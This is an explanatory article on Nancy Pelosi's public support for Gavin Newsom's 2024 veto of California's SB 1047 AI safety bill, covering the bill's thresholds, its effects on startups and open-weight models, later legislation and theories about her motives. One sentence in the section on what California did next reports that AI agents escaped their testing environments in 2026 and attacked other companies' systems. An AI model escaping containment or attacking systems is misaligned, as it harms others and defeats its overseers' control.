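# Nancy Pelosi's Thanks to Gavin Newsom for Vetoing the California AI Safety Bill SB 1047

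## What Pelosi wrote and how it was reported

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The same day, Nancy Pelosi, who had led the Democrats in the US House of Representatives for twenty years, thanked Newsom on X. She wrote of enabling small entrepreneurs and academia, "not big tech", to dominate AI. She had publicly opposed the bill in a statement six weeks earlier, and she took most of the post from the end of that statement.

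### The bill and the veto

SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models, large models costing over $100 million to train, to run safety tests and limit the risks they found (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Fortune, 2024). The bill targeted extreme harms, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to turn off any model they directly controlled. If a covered model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have held its developer liable. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year under rules overseen by a new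 state Board of Frontier Models. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

In August, Wiener removed two provisions from the bill, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. One let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened, and the other created an oversight division in the state's Department of Technology.

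Press reports disagree about the Assembly vote that followed. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, gave the result as 41–16 in its text and 41–9 in a photo caption, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also gives 41–9. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name on 28 August. Forty-one is a bare majority in the 80-seat chamber, so the reporters probably took down a running tally before the last members had voted. San Francisco's two Assembly members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, both voted aye. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 30–9 the next day, according to the official actions listed in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Senators had passed an earlier version 32–1 in May, so opposition among them grew over the summer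 even as Wiener weakened the bill.

Newsom had until 30 September to decide. In his veto letter, the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main complaint was that the bill used a model's size to judge its danger. He argued that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous or worse. In a passage that Engadget quoted, he also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not reject regulation as such, and pointed to 17 narrower AI bills he had signed that year, as KQED's *California Blinks* noted.

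Senator Wiener's office replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) criticized the preference for regulating uses of AI. He argued that if the state lets developers build unsafe systems and only then restricts what people may do with them, it cannot enforce the restrictions.

Neither Newsom nor these two critics framed the dispute as one between large and small companies. In his veto letter, Newsom worried about curtailing innovation and credited California's lead partly to its research and education institutions, which is the closest he came to Pelosi's reason for thanking him.

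### The September post

Pelosi had no vote on SB 1047, because she represented a San Francisco district in Congress and a state bill goes only to the state legislature and the governor. "Speaker Emerita" was an honorary title her House colleagues gave her after she stepped down from the leadership. Her X account is named SpeakerPelosi, which may mislead people who see the post there, but the Speaker in September 2024 was Mike Johnson, a Republican.

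Pelosi had sided with Wiener on an earlier state technology bill. In September 2018 she appeared with him to support his bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. She opened by asking the audience to applaud him, according to her office's *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018).

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes nearly all of Pelosi's very short September post. "AI springs from California," Pelosi wrote. She thanked Newsom for "recognizing the opportunity and responsibility we all share" and described the opportunity as one "to enable small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate." She added a link, most likely to the governor's announcement of the same day.

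Pelosi mentioned neither SB 1047 nor the veto in her post. We can still safely infer that she meant the veto, because she posted within hours of it and took her wording from her own statement against the bill. But anyone who saw the post without the link or the news would not have learned that Newsom had just vetoed an AI safety bill.

Pelosi's thanks fit the announcement much better than the veto letter, and the announcement may explain why she thought of academia. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), Newsom named three people to help lead work on guardrails for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Tino Cuéllar, who sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at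 the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. She was also an entrepreneur, though not a small one. Brice reported that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

Pelosi's House office seems to have issued no press release with the post. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, did issue one that day. "I commend Governor Newsom for his decision to veto SB 1047," she wrote in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She argued that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and were a matter for the federal government. Pelosi gave no reasons that day, but she had given hers in August.

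### From August to September

On 16 August 2024 Pelosi's House office published a press release against the bill (the August statement). Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* is a cached copy of the House page. The first half of the statement covers federal work on AI. Pelosi wrote that President Biden had consulted business, academic and community leaders, and that both chambers of Congress had brought in their own experts. Congress still had to decide whether to legislate standards and guardrails, and which ones. A bipartisan task force led by two Californians, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, was continuing that work. The passage seems meant to suggest that the state legislature was getting ahead of Congress, though she did not say so outright.

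She then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and gave this as the view of "many of us in Congress". Reports such as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quoted the phrase without that qualification. She wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, and thought SB 1047 "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit".

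Pelosi criticised no particular clause of the bill and relied for detail on objections others had made in the previous ten days. Li had warned in a Fortune article on 6 August that the bill would harm the American AI ecosystem. Lofgren had written to Wiener on 7 August with what Pelosi called serious concerns. On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House had sent Newsom a letter opposing the bill, and Pelosi named two of the signers, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. She recommended Li most strongly, describing her as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher" and referring anyone looking for a better path to her. Newsom also turned to Li six weeks later.

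An Assembly committee approved the bill with amendments on 15 August, the day before Pelosi's August statement, and the amended text followed on 19 August. Her statement did not address the changes, so it does not show on its own whether she objected to the bill in its final form.

Pelosi closed by saying that AI springs from California. She called for legislation that would be a model for the nation and the world, and wrote that "we" have the opportunity and responsibility to enable small entrepreneurs and academia, not big tech, to dominate.

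Almost everything in the September post comes from those lines. It opens with the same four words, which were uncontroversial. Wiener's side began from the same premise. The first finding in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* is that California leads the world in AI, through companies "large and small" and its universities. The post again follows the August ending nearly word for word from "opportunity and responsibility" to "dominate", except that Pelosi changed "we have" to "we all share" and credited Newsom with recognising it.

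Pelosi's September statement omits the sentence about model legislation, which changes the meaning of the rest. In August she mentioned small entrepreneurs directly after calling for a good law, so a reader would naturally have taken the law as the way to help them. In September her hope for them became part of her thanks to Newsom for vetoing a bill.

The missing sentence may not mean much. An ordinary post on X holds 280 characters, so Pelosi may have run out of room. She may also have thought model legislation was still on its way, since Newsom had promised that day to keep working with the legislature on the subject in its next session. But she did not describe the law she wanted in either text, so the veto can be compared only with the bill that Newsom stopped.

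Between the two texts, Pelosi spoke about the bill again on KQED's talk programme Forum on 29 August. The Assembly had passed it the day before, and the Senate gave its final agreement that day. She called California "the home, the birthplace of AI" and said it had the technological knowledge and entrepreneurship to act well. She again spoke of responsibility, this time a responsibility "not to pass a bill that does not do the job". Now speaking for herself, she called SB 1047 "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed", and she denied that elections had anything to do with her position.

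These remarks add two things to the August statement. Wiener had finished amending the bill by the time Pelosi made them, so his concessions had evidently not won her over. She had also moved from asking for better legislation to asking California not to pass this bill, which makes her thanks in September a smaller change than the two written texts alone suggest. In the on-air remarks KQED quoted, she objected that the bill would not work and did not mention big tech.

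Newsom also called the bill "well-intentioned" in his veto letter, and Li had said much the same in Fortune. People often say this as a courtesy before refusing something, so the shared wording does not show that Newsom took his reasoning from Pelosi or Li.

### The coverage

Axios included Pelosi's post among the reactions to the veto, directly after thanks to Newsom from Google and OpenAI. A few lines later, it quoted Accountable Tech, a nonprofit, which called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Axios identified Pelosi only as a former House Speaker and did not mention her campaign against the bill in August, so readers who saw that her claim was disputed would not have learned that she was a party to the dispute. TechCrunch reportedly connected the post to her earlier opposition.

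Brice's report for Fortune, by contrast, left out the post and reported only the opposition, writing that Pelosi had "urged Newsom not to sign the bill in order to protect AI innovation". Her published words do not quite support this. She issued the August statement before the bill had passed, addressed it to the public, and asked nothing of the governor. On Forum she spoke about what California ought to do. The House Democrats did write to Newsom, and Brice may have confused that letter with Pelosi's statements, since the same sentence begins with the bill's opponents in Congress and then singles out Pelosi. The motive Brice gives is also not quite accurate, because the warning about harm to the AI industry was mainly Li's, and Pelosi passed it on.

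Pelosi's own statements show only that she opposed the bill in public, though she may also have pressed Newsom in private. In *California Blinks*, KQED reported that local members of Congress were among those who lobbied his office heavily while he considered the bill, but it did not say which members. The article quoted Lofgren for a congressional view of the veto and did not mention Pelosi.

West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) gives a third description of her, listing her with Khanna and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, among politicians "echoing concerns from the tech industry". That description fits poorly with her own words, "not big tech". Whether it is unfair depends on what the veto did for smaller developers.

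Some retellings of the story get details wrong. Pelosi cited the House Democrats' letter a day after Lofgren's group sent it, but she did not sign it. KQED's August report counted her as one of three "Silicon Valley Congress members", although her seat was in San Francisco. The summary above Longterm Wiki's copy of her August statement wrongly credits her with arguing that SB 1047 might drive AI development out of California. OpenAI made that argument in a letter quoted by West Hawaii Today, in which its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state.

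## Did the veto help small entrepreneurs and academia?

Any help the veto gave small developers was indirect. Almost no startup or university would have had duties under SB 1047, but the veto may have protected their access to free models released by larger companies. Opponents of the bill based their case on that access.

### The opponents' case

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A small company that cannot afford to train a large model can take a free one, such as Meta's Llama, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own data. If the law made Meta legally responsible for what others did with the weights, Meta might stop publishing them, and those who cannot afford to train their own models would lose the most.

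In their letter to Newsom, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, Lofgren and other House Democrats called it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do". They added that the methods for testing AI risks were "still in their infancy", which would leave a developer unsure how much testing was enough.

Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that the bill would do most damage to the public sector, academia and "little tech", which were already behind the technology giants. She objected that the original developer would be liable when someone else misused a model. She also feared that the "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, would make programmers hesitate to build on models that might be deleted. She added that computer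 science students learn by studying open-weight models.

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call after the veto that the bill would probably have shut out everyone building on open source, from Meta to academics and nonprofits. He called open source "the fuel for small players getting in" over 25 years of the internet. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, warned that startups would lose access to advanced models and depend more on proprietary ones. Fortune (2024) reported in July that critics expected the bill to concentrate power in a few rich companies. It quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said SB 1047 was not among the sensible proposals for regulating AI.

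None of this requires the bill to cover startups. Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but worried that universities would cross it if they got the public investment she wanted for them. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-model sharing platform Hugging Face, said in Fortune (2024) that the bill's aim of accountability was in line with his company's positions, but noted that public or philanthropic bodies might also train models large enough for the bill to cover.

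### Whom the final text covered

Supporters of the bill responded mainly by pointing to its thresholds. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model counted as a covered model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new one only if it used at least 3×10^25 further operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

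Popular summaries often gave only the dollar figures. Leaving out the operation counts makes little difference for training but a good deal for fine-tuning, as one of the four cases below shows. The comparison assumes that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so a dollar buys 10^18 operations.

A university that spends $200,000 on fine-tuning a covered model gets about 2×10^23 operations. That is 1/150 of the number needed to make it a developer under the bill, so it would have had no duties. It is less clear whether the original developer would have been responsible for the university's copy. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care over "covered model derivatives", and its definition of these includes copies fine-tuned with fewer operations than the limit if the fine-tuning costs more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition leaves out cheaper fine-tuning,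 the most common kind. This was probably a drafting mistake, since it would have made Meta responsible for a stranger's large modification but not for a small one.

A startup that trains its own model for $5 million would clearly have fallen outside the law, since it spends a twentieth of the dollar limit. The agency could not have brought it within the law later by lowering the threshold for computing operations.

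A startup that spends $12 million on fine-tuning a covered model is the hard case. It passes the dollar test, but at the assumed price it has bought only 1.2×10^25 operations, less than half of what the other test requires. The startup would therefore have had no duties, while the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over a model that the startup had changed. Opponents' complaint about liability is most persuasive in this case. If computing became 60 per cent cheaper, the same $12 million would buy the required 3×10^25 operations, and the startup would have taken on all of a developer's duties, including a signed statement of compliance and a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. Those duties would burden a smaller company, although a company that can spend $12 million on one round of fine-tuning is small only compared with others in this industry.

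The last startup builds its product on Meta's free weights and trains nothing large, so it too would have had no duties under the bill. The bill would even have given it some protection by voiding any contract that shifted a developer's liability to its users. But this would also have removed one way for Meta to limit its own risk, and whether the startup gained or lost overall would have depended on whether Meta kept publishing its weights.

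Besides the developers of expensive models, Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* lists operators who rent out very large computer clusters, a group that the usual summaries leave out. These operators would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. None of the four cases comes near that amount.

### Would large developers have stopped publishing weights?

The shutdown duty gave small entrepreneurs and academics little reason to fear the bill. The final text limited the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer, and nobody controls a copy on someone else's computer. Even before the August amendments, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, dated 11 August, that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession, for instance through open-sourcing. Marcus read the bill the same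 way in *Dear Fei-Fei*, his open reply to Li's article. Li was therefore mistaken to fear that programs would be deleted, which was one of her main reasons for expecting harm to universities.

Liability is a better argument for the opponents. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or materially enabled a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. The bill expressly required testing to account for modifications that removed safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot block a dangerous user, as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can, so it would have found it harder to show that its precautions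 were adequate.

Still, Surman went too far in saying that the bill made anyone who creates anything responsible for the whole chain of innovation. The liability applied to covered models and catastrophic harms, and a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have breached that duty. The bill's definition of critical harm also excluded damage from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The sponsors' guide, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said developers could open-source any covered model after testing its safety and reasonably judging its risks. Surman's example was a developer who tests properly and is sued after someone else modifies the model. That developer would have had a good defence but could not have been certain of winning, because the bill described the quality of a developer's safety protocol as relevant "but not conclusive".

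The bill would have capped the civil penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and at 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages, on which the bill set no limit, and after a catastrophe these would have been the larger worry.

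The bill would probably have made some developers more cautious about publishing the weights of their most powerful models. It would not have affected free models below the threshold or removed copies people already had. A small company might have had to wait longer for the best free model, or do without it. It is hard to say how often this would have happened, since the bill never took effect.

### What the August amendments changed

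On 19 August, days after the amendments, Pelosi's congressional allies Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the State Assembly, to acknowledge "great improvements" and added flexibility and clarity. They singled out the new public reporting requirements, which they thought would show more about the true risks of large models. They also supported the protections for whistleblowers and, in principle, CalCompute.

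By then Wiener had also addressed other objections by dropping the power to sue over negligence before any catastrophe. An earlier California State Assembly analysis described the fine-tuning threshold in terms of operations alone, so the $10 million minimum in the final text was a concession to smaller developers. At the price assumed above, the minimum made no immediate difference, because 3×10^25 operations would have cost $30 million anyway. It would have begun to protect startups once computing became much cheaper.

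Lofgren and Eshoo still opposed the bill. They thought the science of testing was too immature to support such a law and that the bill would push developers towards closed models. They also saw a "significant danger" that it would cement the dominance of large AI companies. The usual reassurance that only a few major firms would have to comply worried them further, because those firms could then influence the regulators to protect their own position. The bill had some defence against this, as its new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have included one member from the open-source community and two academics. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

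One of their arguments weakens another. They wrote that restricting open-sourcing in California would not stop people from publishing the same models in another state, where Californians could still download them. If so, the law would have done little for safety, as they said, but it would also have done little to deprive Californian startups of free models. Wiener replied that the duties applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it developed its models. If he was right, a developer could not escape the duties by moving, so the law would have been more effective and the startups' worry more serious.

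### CalCompute and the large companies

Supporters of the bill saw the veto as a loss for small developers, who would have had access to low-cost computing through CalCompute. In August, Sunny Gandhi, an official of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, had cited this benefit in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter to Pelosi and the House Democrats. Gandhi argued that CalCompute would help the developers they were concerned about. After the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, also mentioned the low-cost computing.

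The final bill promised only a plan for CalCompute, not a working cluster. A consortium of 14 people would have drawn up a framework, including the cost and possible sources of funding, and reported to the legislature by 1 January 2026. Even this depended on money in a future state budget. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, complained that CalCompute was now "a mere feasibility study" that might never lead to anything. The veto therefore denied startups and academics a plan that might have led to computers some years later. CalCompute was still the only part of the bill designed to help them, and Pelosi did not mention it when she thanked Newsom for helping them.

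Supporters also pointed to the bill's opponents. Axios listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among them, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave cautious support. Accountable Tech argued that the veto entrenched a status quo in which "Big Tech monopolies" profit without regard for safety. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) blamed the veto on the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry".

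The large companies' opposition is good evidence that they expected the bill to burden them. It is weaker evidence about how the bill would have affected small companies, because a rule can burden a large firm and its smaller customers at once. Meta had the same interest in open weights as the startups that used them. GovTech correctly observed that the arguments in the House Democrats' letter resembled those of large companies that make open models, but that does not make the arguments wrong. Small companies were divided. Fortune (2024) reported in August that various AI startups supported the bill, as did Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion.

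Accountable Tech was right that the veto spared large developers new duties. Its claim that the veto entrenched them is harder to support, because the bill would not have removed their advantages either, and CalCompute was too uncertain to add much weight to the claim.

### Newsom's objection about smaller models

Newsom's reasons for the veto fit badly with Pelosi's thanks. If legislators took seriously the governor's office's warning about smaller models, they would write rules for more developers, including small ones. Wiener cited the bill's exemption as proof that startups were safe, but Newsom saw it as a weakness. thezvi put part of the warning in bold and told readers to read it again.

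Newsom hinted at an alternative, which was to judge AI systems by where and how people use them. He did not propose regulating small developers, but this approach would also reach small firms. A five-person startup selling software that screens medical scans works in a high-risk setting, however little it spent on training. Some entrepreneurs still preferred this approach. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, told Fortune in July that practical legislation should deal with particular uses, such as autonomous weapons or voice-cloning scams.

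Lofgren and Eshoo faced a similar difficulty when they asked legislators to find ways for small firms "to safely comply with the same requirements as large firms". This might stop large companies from shaping the rules in their own favor, but it would do so by giving small companies duties that SB 1047 had spared them.

### What California did next

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, kept the focus on large developers but changed how the state identifies them. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an amendment added a revenue test of $100 million a year, expressly to avoid overburdening startups. The threshold was $500 million by the time Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. Companies above it have the heaviest duties, while smaller ones that train a model with more than 10^26 operations have lighter duties. SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so a startup could fall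 under those lighter duties as computing gets cheaper. The veto mostly just delayed CalCompute, because SB 53 kept it, again as a framework for a consortium to draw up once the state provided money.

Wiener dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Under the committee's version, developers only had to disclose whether they could. Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of the measures Newsom wanted to explore came from the bill he had vetoed.

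In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to require a kill switch for frontier models, with independent checks that it works. He also asked about placing outside auditors inside the laboratories of "all large frontier developers". The order did not impose these measures on developers. Newsom had objected two years earlier to a bill that covered only the largest models, but he was again considering rules for the largest companies first.

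The order may be riskier for open-weight models than SB 1047 was. Wiener had limited the bill's shutdown requirement to models the developer controlled, but Newsom's request for a kill switch has no such limit. If the legislature adopted a kill switch requirement without that limit, developers could hardly publish weights at all, and Li's 2024 objection would apply much more strongly than it did to SB 1047.

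Evidence from December 2026 is relevant to both sides of the argument about size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quoted the remark that many "used considerably less" and noted that the totals cover every stage of training. A commenter there added that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

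One of the leading companies trained most of its models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so an ordinary startup or university would have been far below that threshold. This supports Wiener's assurance that the bill would not reach them. It also strengthens Newsom's objection, because SB 1047's original threshold would have missed most of that year's Claude models, including some of the most capable. The state agency could have lowered the number of operations from 2027, but it could not have changed the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law, whether a startup or Google had built it.

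## How supporters and opponents explained her role

Some supporters of SB 1047 doubted that Pelosi opposed it out of concern for small entrepreneurs. They pointed to technology donors, her husband's shares, or Wiener's hopes of taking her seat in Congress. Some also thought her opposition ensured the bill's defeat. Her motive and her influence are separate questions, since she could have persuaded Newsom out of sincere conviction, or opposed the bill out of rivalry with Wiener without affecting Newsom's decision.

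### Her influence on the veto

The boldest claim came from Garrison Lovely, a journalist then writing a book on the economics and politics of AI, who wrote in The Guardian soon after the veto that the bill's "death knell probably came from" Pelosi. He gave little support for this, noting that her August statement cited Li's article and the House Democrats' letter but not explaining how the statement had influenced Newsom. Elsewhere in the article he mainly blamed the AI industry, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which he said had hired lobbyists with close ties to the governor.

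Politico's White and Korte (2024) were more cautious about her role. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, they called the opposition of Bay Area Democrats in Congress "another blow to Wiener and his allies". They wrote that it began with Lofgren and culminated with Pelosi, "who is close to Newsom", and that she praised him on X less than an hour after the veto. But they counted the veto among Newsom's least surprising moves of the year. If they were right, he would probably have vetoed the bill without her opposition.

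Newsom had reasons to veto the bill apart from Pelosi's opposition. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that he was unlikely to sign a bill with "that much organized local opposition", especially from an industry whose fortunes cause large swings in the state's income tax revenue. Earlier in September, Newsom had said of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness." He had already made a similar argument when rejecting limits on self-driving trucks.

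Other accounts credited or blamed other people. Roll Call named eight House Democrats, Google and Mozilla among the critics who had urged a veto, and did not mention Pelosi. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, emphasized the influence of donors. She told White and Korte that it was hard to go up against "people like a Ron Conway or other mega-billionaires", particularly for a governor who might run for president. Conway is a technology investor who had long given money to Democrats. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article in favour of the bill, also said that Conway had reportedly lobbied hard to kill it.

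Pelosi's August statement did not stop the legislature, which passed the bill within two weeks. According to White and Korte, Lofgren personally contacted lawmakers before a key vote and still lost. These defeats are weaker evidence about Pelosi's influence on Newsom, who had to consider the whole state's revenue and perhaps a national campaign.

No published account appears to record a call, meeting or letter between Pelosi and Newsom about SB 1047, though she may have spoken to him in private. Fortune called her a "political power broker" but cited no instance of her urging him not to sign. Lofgren's approaches to Newsom are much better documented. She wrote to him, and a Roll Call photograph shows them sitting together at the Democratic National Convention a few days later.

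The veto letter does little to show whether Pelosi influenced Newsom. Its phrase "well-intentioned" is too common to be evidence of her influence, and her August statement did not raise his main objection, which was about smaller models. Newsom's choice of Li as an adviser seems a better sign of Pelosi's influence, because Pelosi had recommended Li so strongly. But White and Korte reported that Li had interviewed Newsom on stage earlier in 2024, so he did not need Pelosi to introduce them.

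If Pelosi made a difference, she most likely did it by making a veto easier to defend. Lovely cited six statewide polls that found strong majorities in favour of the bill, though groups sympathetic to it had commissioned or conducted them. In a September poll that one such group designed with an opponent of the bill, 62 per cent of Californians still supported it. A Democratic governor who vetoes a popular Democratic bill risks looking as if he has given in to industry, but the risk is smaller when one of the country's best-known Democrats has already called the bill ill informed. This is an inference from the politics, and nobody in Newsom's office seems to have confirmed it.

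Opponents of the bill did not give Pelosi much credit. OpenAI, quoted by Axios, expressed appreciation for Newsom's "commitment to maintaining California's role as a global leader in AI innovation". Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked the governor for siding with "California Dynamism". Conway and two other prominent technology investors, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, also praised Newsom. None of them named Pelosi in the remarks that reporters quoted. Jim Wunderman, whose Bay Area Council represents large technology companies among others, attributed the veto to Newsom's own wish to advance AI. People usually thank whoever made the decision, so the omission is weak evidence against Pelosi's influence. But it means the claim that she killed the bill comes almost entirely from the bill's supporters.

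### Policy conviction

Pelosi gave policy reasons for her opposition, saying that California had a responsibility to act on AI but that this bill would not fulfill it. The Voice of San Francisco also presented the dispute as one about policy, quoting her August statement alongside Lofgren's complaint that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters and largely ignored harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that he was only asking the largest developers to perform safety tests they had all already promised to perform.

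Several facts fit her explanation. The eight House Democrats had taken the same position a day earlier, and they had no obvious stake in who succeeded her. London Breed, whom KQED called a longtime ally of Wiener, also wrote that the bill needed more work. Pelosi had supported Wiener's net neutrality bill in 2018, so she had no general objection to California regulating technology or to Wiener doing it.

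Pelosi's "not big tech" line may also have come from Li, who had already defended academia and "little tech" in her August article. After the veto, when critics objected to Li advising Newsom while running a startup, Li told White and Korte that safeguards needed people from "academia and the start-up ecosystem" and that Big Tech still had the biggest seat at the table. Pelosi drew the same contrast, and she may simply have believed the expert she recommended.

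Supporters of the bill thought Pelosi had chosen her expert badly. Transformer complained that she had called the bill ill informed while ignoring endorsements from many prominent researchers, including two of the "godfathers of AI". It added that federal legislation, which opponents preferred, had no chance against Republican resistance. Lovely objected that Li had not disclosed in her Fortune article that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her startup. These criticisms of Pelosi's judgment and sources are fair, but they aren't evidence that she was insincere, because politicians often rely on one trusted expert and overlook others.

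### Donors and shares

Transformer called the motives of the bill's Democratic opponents "transparent" and attributed them to Silicon Valley's influence over the party. As evidence about Pelosi, it said that Conway was close to both her and Newsom and owned stakes in the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. It did not report that Conway had asked her to oppose the bill. Conway had also supported Wiener in the past, according to White and Korte, and Anthropic gave the bill cautious support.

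Lovely reported that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, the first three names on the House Democrats' letter, had together taken more than $4 million in political contributions from the industry. Nearly $1 million of that came from Google, but he gave no total for Pelosi.

Khanna's later record also complicates the inference from donations. By November 2026 he had proposed federal AI legislation, which Wiener cited as an example when calling for a strong federal regulator, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Accepting technology money and opposing SB 1047 evidently had not committed Khanna to leaving AI unregulated. Pelosi does not appear to have answered the claim about donors directly. Her closest reply is the phrase "not big tech", which her critics had no reason to take at face value.

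Lovely reported that Pelosi's financial disclosure for 2023 showed her husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in stocks and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The range is wide because members of Congress disclose holdings in broad bands. When Lovely asked whether the investments created a conflict of interest, her spokesperson replied that Pelosi "does not own any stocks" and has "no prior knowledge or subsequent involvement in any transactions".

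That reply addresses a charge Lovely had not made, of directing or profiting from particular trades. It does not address whether her husband's holdings gave the household an interest in how the state regulated AI, which they plainly did. It is doubtful that this interest was large enough to matter. Each of the four companies was worth more than a trillion dollars in 2024, and a duty to test the largest models would have cost them little by comparison. The companies' positions also differed, since Google fought the bill while Amazon was an investor in Anthropic. Lovely documented the shares and the question he put to her office, but neither he nor anyone else has shown that the shares affected her position.

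### Rivalry with Wiener

Before the legislature had finished with the bill, Politico became the first to report the theory that Pelosi's real target was Wiener. He wanted her House seat, and many people in San Francisco politics expected her daughter Christine Pelosi to run for it too. After the veto, White and Korte described Pelosi's intervention as "widely seen as an effort to undercut Wiener", but quoted no one who saw it that way. Lovely also mentioned the theory, describing it as speculation that Pelosi might be trying to "clear the field".

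Pelosi dismissed Politico's account on KQED's Forum on 29 August 2024, saying, "They don't know what they're talking about." According to KQED, she added that she did not want California "going down a bad path on something this serious", and that the matter had "nothing to do with elections".

Her denial is weak evidence, since a politician with such a motive would also deny it. The timing is weak evidence too, because any opponent had reason to speak in August, when the bill was nearing its final votes. It is also unclear how opposing the bill would have helped Christine. Speaking against a popular measure was a poor way to turn voters against Wiener, who wrote it. Defeating it could have denied him a famous law to campaign on, but he was free to introduce another bill, and Newsom had signed that one, SB 53, by the time Wiener ran for Congress.

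### The contest for her seat

Wiener announced his candidacy for Pelosi's House seat on 22 October 2025, when she was 85 and had not yet said whether she would run again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prominent California Senator Makes Bid for Pelosi House Seat* (2025). She announced her retirement on 6 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pelosi’s Retirement Throws Open Race for San Francisco Seat* (2025).

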